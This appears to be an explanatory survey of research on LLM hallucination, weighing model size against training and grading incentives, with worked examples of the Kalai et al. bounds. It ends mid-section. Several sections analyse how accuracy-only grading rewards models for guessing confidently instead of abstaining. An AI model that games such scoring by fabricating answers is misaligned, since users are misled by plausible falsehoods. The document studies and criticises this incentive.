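# Is factual accuracy in language models limited by model size or by the training objective?

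## What the dispute is about and how accuracy is measured

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, to look things up. Many of the answers are right, but others are wrong, and some of those are entirely made up. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, and none was correct.

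Researchers explain factual errors in language models in two ways. One explanation is that the model is too small to hold the facts. The other is that training favours plausible text and confident guesses, so a model of any size would keep making up facts. Whether the two explanations conflict depends on what counts as an error.

### How a model comes to state facts

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. "Model size" means the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A standard model has no separate table of facts, so when it answers closed-book, without search or documents, its answer about Dante's birthplace comes from the same network that handles its grammar.

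Developers first set the parameters by pretraining. The model works through a huge body of text, predicting each word from the words before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the words that really occur more probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to real text:

$$L(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

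Here $p$ is the distribution of real text and $\hat{p}$ is the model's approximation to it. If the model gives "Florence" a probability of 1/2 in the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", the loss on that word is $-\log_2(1/2) = 1$ bit. At a probability of 1/1,024, the loss is 10 bits. Training on text that repeats the fact many times therefore raises the probability of "Florence". But the formula has no term for truth, so training on text that placed Dante's birth in Rome would raise the probability of "Rome" in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, also notes that the training text has no true/false labels.

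Bits also measure how much there is to remember. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. A birthday can fall on any of 365 days, so it carries $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. Li puts a founding year between 1500 and 2025 at about 9 bits, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) counts about 47.6 bits for an invented person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model has to store each birthday separately because it can't work out one person's from other people's, whereas a single spelling rule covers thousands of words. Storage capacity is the number of bits of factual information that a model's parameters can hold, and dividing it by the parameter count gives bits per parameter.

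Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whether "I don't know" ever scores well depends on the grader. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, described the usual arrangement on a podcast covered by IBM Think as "You got this right, have a cookie". Under this arrangement, a model that abstains gets no reward.

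### Right, wrong and unanswered

Most of the measurements in this field come from short questions with a single correct answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented a set of 4,326 of them, along with a grader that sorts every reply into correct, incorrect or not attempted. Divide each count by the number of questions and the results are the accuracy, the error rate and the abstention rate. Every reply falls into exactly one class, so

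$$\text{accuracy} + \text{error rate} + \text{abstention rate} = 1.$$

Accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. In SimpleQA results reported by OpenAI, its older model o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead by two points, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

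"Hallucination rate" is a slippery term, because sources define it differently. OpenAI uses it for the error rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions, divide the wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

where $i$ counts incorrect answers, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions. From here on the term has this meaning unless a source departs from it. By this measure o4-mini scores 75/76, or 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26/78, or 33%. The number isolates what a model does when it has no right answer to give. It has a weakness as a yardstick between models, since each model misses a different set of questions, and a model that knows more gets tested on a harder remainder. The wording of the test matters too: Jackson and colleagues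 told every model to answer only if confident, and another instruction would have produced other abstention rates.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is correct on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. OpenAI measured calibration on SimpleQA by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, and also by asking the same question 100 times and checking whether the more frequent answers were more often right. Stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high. Good calibration does not require knowledge. A model that gives every day of the year a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about a stranger's birthday, but if it names a day, it will nearly always be wrong.

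### One hundred invented questions

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers 40 questions correctly from its training and guesses on the other 60, getting 3 of those right. Model B answers 25 correctly from its training and abstains on the other 75.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 + 3 = 43 | 25 |
| Wrong | 57 | 0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 43% | 25% |
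| Error rate | 57% | 0% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate | 57/57 = 100% | 0/75 = 0% |

Measuring calibration also requires the confidence attached to each answer. If A assigns 90% confidence to every answer but is right 43% of the time, it is badly overconfident. If B assigns 100% confidence to its 25 answers, all of which are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on them.

A's accuracy is 18 points higher than B's, but B never fabricates, meaning that it never gives a plausible false answer when it could have abstained. Fifteen of the 18 points come from facts that A has learned and B has not. The other 3 come from guessing, which also produced 57 false answers. If A abstained instead of guessing, its accuracy would drop to 40% and its error rate to zero, though it would hold the same facts. If B guessed instead of abstaining, with A's success rate of one in twenty, it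 would gain about 4 correct answers and add about 71 wrong ones. A lack of knowledge therefore raises the error rate only in a model that guesses.

Some real pairs of models show this pattern. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and other entities, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are nearly equal in size, each matched the reference descriptions in 38.8% of cases. Llama gave false descriptions in 30.0% of all cases and Gemma in 58.7%. Nearly all of that difference is due to Llama abstaining more often. Parameter count can hardly explain it, but the comparison does not show which part of the two developers' training does.

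### Where the two explanations come from

The size explanation grew out of work that treated language models as databases. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had six models rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word first. On some 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, the best model, BERT-large, scored 32.3% on average. A conventional system that extracted facts from text, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. The next question was how many facts a model's parameters could hold, and Roberts and colleagues tied the answer to model size in 2020.

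The 2019 results are weak evidence about the effect of size. BERT-large has 340 million parameters and BERT-base has 110 million, yet BERT-base scored only slightly lower, at 31.1%. Two versions of another model, ELMo, had the same 93.6 million parameters but different training text, and they scored 4.7% and 7.1%. The test also didn't let models abstain, because some word always ranks first. When BERT-large missed, it generally chose a word of the right type. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, it ranked Rome slightly ahead of Florence. Later critics doubted that such scores measure stored facts at all. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) reviews their findings, including that some names revealed the answer and that models gave contradictory answers when the wording changed. Razniewski, Yates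 and colleagues concluded in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021) that a language model cannot replace an explicit knowledge base, though it can help to build one.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made an early version of the argument that the training objective limits accuracy. People write down misconceptions, so a model that imitates their text well will repeat them. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to imitate the text better and therefore repeat more misconceptions. In the current version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining produces false statements about rare facts even when the data contains no errors, and that grading by accuracy then encourages models to keep guessing.

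### Strong and weak forms

Each explanation comes in a strong and a weak form, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

- Size, strong: models are wrong because they have too few parameters.
- Size, weak: the number of parameters caps how many facts a model can store.
- Objective, strong: fabrication would persist at any size.
- Objective, weak: training decides whether a model guesses or abstains when it does not know.

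The two weak claims fit together, and simple arithmetic shows how. The error rate equals the share of questions that a model answers minus the share that it answers correctly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) adds a ceiling. If a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the model carries $I$ bits of information about the right one, then however long the model reasons,

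$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}, \qquad \text{error rate} \ge \text{answer rate} - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

Specifying a birthday takes about 8.5 bits ($\log_2 m$, where $m$ is the number of possible dates). A model that stores only 2 bits about each birthday can answer at most 35% of birthday questions correctly. If it answers every question, it must get at least 65% of them wrong. If it answers only half, it could give false answers to as few as 15% of all the questions. Storing more information can raise the 35% limit, and training can change how many questions the model answers.

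The weak size claim is also compatible with the strong objective claim. Kalai and colleagues note that some questions have no findable answer, such as a birthday that no document lists. A model that always answers will fabricate answers to these questions, however many other facts it can store. "At any size" has to mean at any size under present training and grading, because they also describe a system that would never fabricate. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

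The strong size claim is ambiguous because "wrong" has two possible meanings. If it means "fails to give the correct answer", the claim is about accuracy and is compatible with the weak objective claim. If it means "states a falsehood", Model B is a counterexample, since it has less knowledge than Model A but produces no false statements. OpenAI gives the similar example of a small model with no Māori, which can output "I don't know" in response to a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. If both strong claims are about false statements, they contradict each other, because the size claim implies that enough parameters would end fabrication and the objective claim implies that they would not.

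The main authors on each side defend weaker claims than the strong forms. Li argues that storing $F$ facts takes at least $F$ divided by the bits per parameter, in parameters. Kalai and colleagues list "poor models", which cannot represent a pattern or fit it badly, among the causes of error, so model size could still matter in their account. Their theory does not determine how much each cause contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing capability and the incentive to answer, but do not separate the two empirically.

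Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. A proof applies to every model that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't establish how closely commercial chatbots meet them. In controlled experiments, researchers train models on invented facts so that they know exactly what each model has seen. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used this method and found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, though the training text was far tidier than the web. Comparisons of released models, such as Li's calibration on 93 models of known size, examine real systems, but models that differ in size usually also differ in training data and post-training. Other studies test what a model has stored. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the correct answer was already available when the model committed to an answer. Some designs move facts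 out of the main weights. IBM's Larimar, for example, puts them in a memory that users can edit, which reduces how much the parameters must store, but the model can still guess when the memory has no answer.

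## Proofs that training on text and grading by accuracy produce falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues support their claim about pretraining with a theorem about base models. They support their claim about grading with an argument about incentives, which is meant to explain why post-training has not removed the falsehoods that pretraining produces.

### From recognising valid statements to writing them

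A proof that base models err cannot cover every possible model, because some make no errors. The OpenAI preprint of September 2025 gives three examples: a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, one that repeats random passages from an error-free training set, and one that matches the true distribution of text exactly. The first two are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimises, and the third would need a prohibitive amount of data. The theorem covers models that predict new text well but don't match its distribution exactly.

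Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. For hallucinations, $E$ contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood in it. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that gives the errors no probability at all. The model $\hat{p}$ usually gives them some, and its error rate is the total:

$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(E) = \Pr_{x \sim \hat{p}}[x \in E].$$

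The proof then uses a second task, called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier sees one text at a time and labels it + for valid or − for error. Half of the test texts come from $p$, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$.

A language model can do this task without any further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text + if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$ and − otherwise, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. The threshold is the probability that each error would get if the model spread everything it had evenly over the errors. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test texts that this rule mislabels, and $T$ for the set of texts above the threshold. Then, for any model,

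$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|.$$

So if a model's probabilities poorly separate true statements from false ones, the model will also write false statements, at about twice the rate at which it mislabels statements as true or false. The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

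Suppose, for example, that 100 people appear equally often in the text, always in sentences like "Mia's birthday is 1 April". There are 100 true sentences and 36,400 false ones, so the threshold is 1/36,400. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those sentences its correct probability of 1/100. It has learned only the names of the other 20 people, so it spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over the 7,300 possible sentences about them, at 1/36,500 each. This is just under the threshold, so the rule labels all 7,300 sentences as errors, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. The 80 sentences above the threshold have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the real text, so $\delta$ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. The model's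 actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The proof handles the two sides of the threshold separately. A false text above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$ under the model, but only a $1/(2|E|)$ chance of being drawn in the Is-It-Valid test. Such texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the mislabelling rate. Below the threshold, the mislabelled texts are valid ones, like the 20 true birthdays in the example. In that example, 20% of real text falls below the threshold, and if $\delta$ is small, so does about 20% of the model's output. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$ under the model, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the model's output below the threshold must be errors.

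### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The theorem would be empty if $\delta$ could be large, so much depends on the claim that pretraining keeps it small. Kalai and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment. Take a trained model, multiply all its probabilities above the threshold by a factor $s$, and rescale everything to sum to one. The slope of the cross-entropy loss at $s = 1$ is

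$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(T) - p(T),$$

and its magnitude is exactly $\delta$. If the model puts 70% of its probability above the threshold and real text puts only 60% there, the slope is 0.1, and moving $s$ slightly below 1 lowers the loss. A model at a local minimum has no such improvement left, so its $\delta$ is zero. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to imitate the rescaling and that training has got close to a minimum. It asks very little of the model otherwise. A model that gives every text the same probability also has a $\delta$ of zero, and it has learned nothing.

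A model can avoid errors by being miscalibrated, which the same term, $\delta$, measures. If the model in the example instead writes "I don't know this person's birthday" about the 20 people whose dates it lacks, its error rate drops to zero, because those sentences count as valid. But all of its probability then lies above the threshold, compared with 80% for real text, so $\delta$ is 20% and the lower bound falls below zero.

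Cross-entropy penalizes a model for replacing its guesses with "I don't know". When the training text states an unfamiliar person's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates has a loss of 8.5 bits on the date. A model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other 1% over the dates has a loss of about 15.2 bits. Adding abstentions to the training text would not solve the problem either, according to Kalai and colleagues. A calibrated model would learn to abstain at the rate found in the text, which has little to do with whether the model has learned the fact.

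Post-training can break calibration, and it seems to do so. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reprint OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so. The theorem uses a different kind of calibration, but the change is in the direction the theory would suggest. The bound therefore applies to base models and largely not to the chatbots that people use. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's companion post lists inevitability as a common misconception because models can abstain.

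### Facts that appear once

Getting a number out of the theorem requires a type of fact for which the mislabelling rate has to be high. Kalai and Vempala had identified one such type, arbitrary facts, before the general theorem existed. These are facts with no rule behind them, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They differ from systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to new cases. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which came out in 1977 although nothing about the book dictates that year.

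A model that has never seen an arbitrary fact can only guess it. How often it has to guess depends on what share of such facts is missing from the training text, which is hard to count directly. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this share, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. If one mention is removed at random, the other 999 will include the same person unless that person's birthday was mentioned only once. The share of mentions whose person appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next mention, from outside the training set, will be about someone new.

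This gives the theory's best-known prediction. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% is a share of mentions, which can differ greatly from the share of people. For example, if 200 people appear once each and 80 people appear ten times each, the people who appear once account for 20% of the 1,000 mentions but 71% of the people.

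The proof allows a model to memorise every birthday it has seen, even those it saw only once, so its errors are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. The birthdays that appeared once serve only to estimate how common such people are. A real model may well forget some of the facts it saw once, which would add to the errors.

Kalai and Vempala proved their version for text that a model produces without a prompt and without the option of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to training text that contains "I don't know". They assume that the right answer to each question is random and independent of all the others. With $\text{sr}$ for the singleton rate, meaning the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples $N$, they show that with 99% probability

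$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, or 364 for a birthday. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two correction terms take off about 0.5 and 1.5 points, leaving 18% before miscalibration. With only 10,000 examples the last correction would be about 90 points, and the formula would guarantee nothing.

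The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues' supplement describes a simple algorithm that nearly reaches it. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. For every other question, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

The 20% figure is an illustration, as is Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about people's lunches might occur only once. They give reasons to expect many facts to appear only once even in a training set that covers most of the web. Developers remove duplicate documents, and many public records, such as the minutes of local meetings, contain details that appear nowhere else. Obituaries are another likely source of such facts, according to Kalai and colleagues.

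### A test with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They built training sets in which the number of times each fact was repeated was drawn from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts appeared very often and most appeared rarely. By changing the shape of the distribution, they varied the share of facts that appeared once while keeping the training set the same size.

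Their first models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. A record counted as a hallucination if it did not match a real film, for instance by pairing a film with the wrong director. As the share of one-offs rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate (the share of generated records that were false) rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

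A rise of half a point per point is slower than the 20%-for-20% rule might suggest, but miscalibration rose along with the share of one-offs, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns did not check whether the inequality held in each case. When they treated it as an equation, the coefficients varied greatly with the model's type, its capacity and the data, so they used it as a guide to the direction of the effects.

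They then fine-tuned four small neural language models, T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large, on 10,000 invented biographies. One-offs made up between 15.5% and 99.8% of the training data. Again, models trained on fewer one-offs hallucinated less, and they also learned faster.

The more telling experiment changed miscalibration while keeping the share of one-offs at 27.65%. Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each, which made the model overconfident about the repeated biographies. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, as the theory would allow. But its accuracy at filling in a blank, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same, when it would have kept improving without the intervention. The hallucination rate fell because the model, when writing freely, wrote more often about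 people whose details it had learned well, which it can't do when a user asks about a particular person.

The treatment's effect had the same direction in both sizes of T5 and in both sizes of GPT-2, but the two families responded differently. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. The theorem neither predicts nor rules out that reversal, since it only sets a minimum.

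These results support the link between rare facts and fabrication, but the models were small, learned the facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and had no option to abstain. The article, published in February 2026, also lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the theorem.

### Where model size enters

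The bound for arbitrary facts doesn't include a parameter count, because no model, however large, can learn a date that was never in its training text. The missing birthdays could be chosen at random after training had finished, and the model would be exactly the same. By contrast, almost every country's capital appears many times in the text, so the singleton rate is near zero and the bound doesn't explain any errors a model makes about capitals.

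One possible cause is a poor model, which the general theorem also covers. Let $\text{opt}(G)$ be the lowest mislabelling rate that any setting of the parameters can achieve, using whatever threshold works best. The theorem then gives

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{opt}(G) - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta,$$

where $|V_c|$ is the number of valid answers to question $c$. If a network has too few parameters to capture some pattern, its $\text{opt}(G)$ is high and so is its minimum error rate.

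Their worked example is the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. The example uses two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", whose valid endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model treats them identically. If they come up equally often, it will be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, but a model that used more of the sentence would get both right.

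The limit in this example is how much of the sentence the model takes as input, and adding parameters without lengthening that input would change nothing. Letter counting is a similar problem for current models. According to the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials. The right answer is one. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which often cover several letters, and this makes counting letters awkward for models of any size.

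Model size is most relevant to the argument in the case of invented references. Most books and articles appear in several places, such as library catalogues, their authors' web pages and other people's bibliographies, so the theorem doesn't explain why models have been notorious for making up titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one explanation. They note that a model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to encode everything else the model has learned. Kalai and colleagues make the related point that a database of titles from the same training data would be more reliable than a neural network. Neither paper calculates how many parameters would be enough, though Guo and Li have a separate theorem about models with too little memory.

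### A proof about every computable model

Another group of proofs draws a broader conclusion from the theory of computation. Xu and colleagues (2024) argued that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its size, design or training data. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, restate the theorem in a slightly stronger form but dispute its importance.

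The proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard way to construct something that differs from every item on a list. Every language model is a computer program, so one can list them all as $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and so on. One can also list all possible questions as $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and so on. One can then define a world in which the only acceptable answer to question $s_i$ is some text that none of the first $i$ models gives. Such a text always exists, because there are infinitely many texts and only $i$ models to avoid. In this world, model $h_7$ is wrong on question $s_7$ and every later question. Every other model is also wrong from the question that shares its number onwards.

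Two features of this construction limit what it can show about factual accuracy. First, the true answers are chosen to make the models fail, so they need not resemble facts about birthdays or books. Second, the theorem counts every unacceptable output as a hallucination. The list of models includes one that always replies "I don't know", and the invented world makes that reply unacceptable on infinitely many questions. The theorem therefore shows that models fail to give the right answer, but not that they have to fabricate one.

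Suzuki and colleagues instead object that infinitely many questions can still be a negligible share of what people ask. Suppose that question $s_1$ comes up half the time, $s_2$ a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that fails on every question from $s_{21}$ onwards fails on infinitely many, but the chance of meeting one is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. They prove that, with enough training data of sufficient quality and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The proof assumes some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, but nothing about grammar, meaning or the true answers. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit shown by the diagonal argument.

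That is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but it is little help to anyone building a model, because "enough" data can be an enormous amount. It also doesn't refute the once-seen bound. Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents at random from the same distribution they use to judge calibration, although Suzuki and colleagues set their result aside as a case where the training data and the real world have different distributions. The two results are compatible because, as the training set grows, a fixed collection of facts is repeated more often and the share seen only once shrinks towards zero. That share may shrink slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of the distinct items appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows.

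### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to abstain, and they have had some success in reducing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading discourages abstaining because it scores "I don't know" the same as a mistake. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains is certain to get nothing. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing should earn about 3 points and produce about 997 false statements. The argument holds whatever the test-taker believes, since at least one answer always has some chance of being right.

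The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose that a model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$ points, with one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining. At confidence $q$ the expected score of an answer is

$$q - (1 - q)\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

which is above zero only when $q > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score is $4q - 3$. A model that is 80% confident expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% confident expects to lose 0.2. The random birthday guess now has an expected score of almost −3. The table shows how the penalty changes the value of an answer that a model holds with 60% confidence.

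| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some issues, which may include hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing false statements.

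The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with the same main inequality as the preprint and a new title that puts evaluation first. The *Nature* version proposes "open rubrics", which state in the question how the grader will score errors, and adds an experiment run in February 2026. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models the SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

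| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 1 with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The score at penalty 1 is accuracy minus the error rate, from which we can calculate that the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of the questions to about 9%. It also lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points, so a developer who compared the two versions by accuracy would reject the one that made fewer errors. The same is true of the other three models. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the score of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the rule also showed that GPT-5-mini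 had been withholding answers, since it overtook o4-mini on accuracy once it was told that errors carried no penalty.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain every time. The question stated the penalty for an error, but telling a model the scoring rules does not make its confidence accurate.

These results make a good case that accuracy rewards guessing, but they do not establish that this is why chatbots fabricate. In a talk, Vempala called the 2025 work with his OpenAI co-authors "entirely theoretical". The 2026 experiment used models that had already been trained to measure how different scoring rules rank a safeguard. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise for benchmark scores throughout, from the choice of data to the choice of algorithm, but they do not measure how much fabrication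 results. Measuring that would require training the same model under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary tests have a practical advantage, because users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

OpenAI argues in its companion post that avoiding hallucination does not require the intelligence of a larger model, and that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. Its example is a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so. Neither the theorem nor the SimpleQA experiment tests this claim, and the example is a favourable one, because the model can tell from the language of the question that it should abstain. A small model that has retained some birthdays but not others has no such signal, since the questions all look alike. It has to work out for each person whether the date it produces is remembered or guessed.

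## Why a model short of memory would guess rather than forget

The once-seen bound would apply even to a model with unlimited memory, because it concerns people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. Other proofs cover a model that was trained on every fact it will be asked about but has too little memory to store them all.

### How many facts fit in a given memory

A memory of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ states. If the facts could have turned out in more than $2^B$ ways, at least two of those ways leave the memory in the same state. The model then gives the same answers in both cases, so in at least one of them some answer is not the right one.

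Facts that can't be derived from one another use up states quickly, because each new fact multiplies the number of possible combinations. A thousand birthdays have $365^{1000}$ possible combinations, so storing them all without error takes about 8,500 bits. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) gives the example of facts with ten possible answers each. Each fact takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, so a 160-bit memory can hold about 48 of them.

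Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the same kind of counting to argue that every model of finite size must hallucinate about some arbitrary facts. But their lemma, like the diagonal argument, treats "I don't know" as a hallucination. Counting shows that a model with too little memory must lose some information, but not whether the model will leave questions unanswered or answer them wrongly.

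### True claims among plausible ones

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines what form the loss takes. The model in the paper judges claims instead of answering questions. There are $u$ plausible claims, such as "Mia's birthday is 1 April", of which $n$, chosen at random, are true and the rest count as false. The model has read all $n$ facts. When shown a claim, it returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the claim is one of those facts. With enough memory it would never make a mistake, because it could reject every claim it had not read.

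Computer scientists call this task membership testing, and a simple tool for it is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each item in the set, a fixed formula picks a few positions in the row, and the filter changes the bits there to 1. To check an item later, the filter looks up that item's positions and rejects the item if any bit there is still 0. If all of them are 1, it accepts the item, even though other items may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore never rejects a member of the set, but it accepts some outsiders. A shorter row produces more false acceptances but still no false rejections.

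We can calculate the minimum memory that any filter of this kind needs. Suppose that in each state the filter accepts a fraction $q$ of all claims. A state works for a set of $n$ facts only if the filter accepts all of them, which is true for at most a fraction $q^n$ of all possible sets. Covering every possible set therefore takes at least $(1/q)^n$ states, or $\log_2(1/q)$ bits per fact. Each extra bit per fact halves the number of claims that the filter accepts.

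### The best use of too little memory

Guo and Li's theorem extends this result to models that give graded confidence and may also reject some facts. When facts are rare among plausible claims, the memory needed per fact is at least the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions of confidence scores:

$$\frac{\text{memory}}{n} \ge \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}.$$

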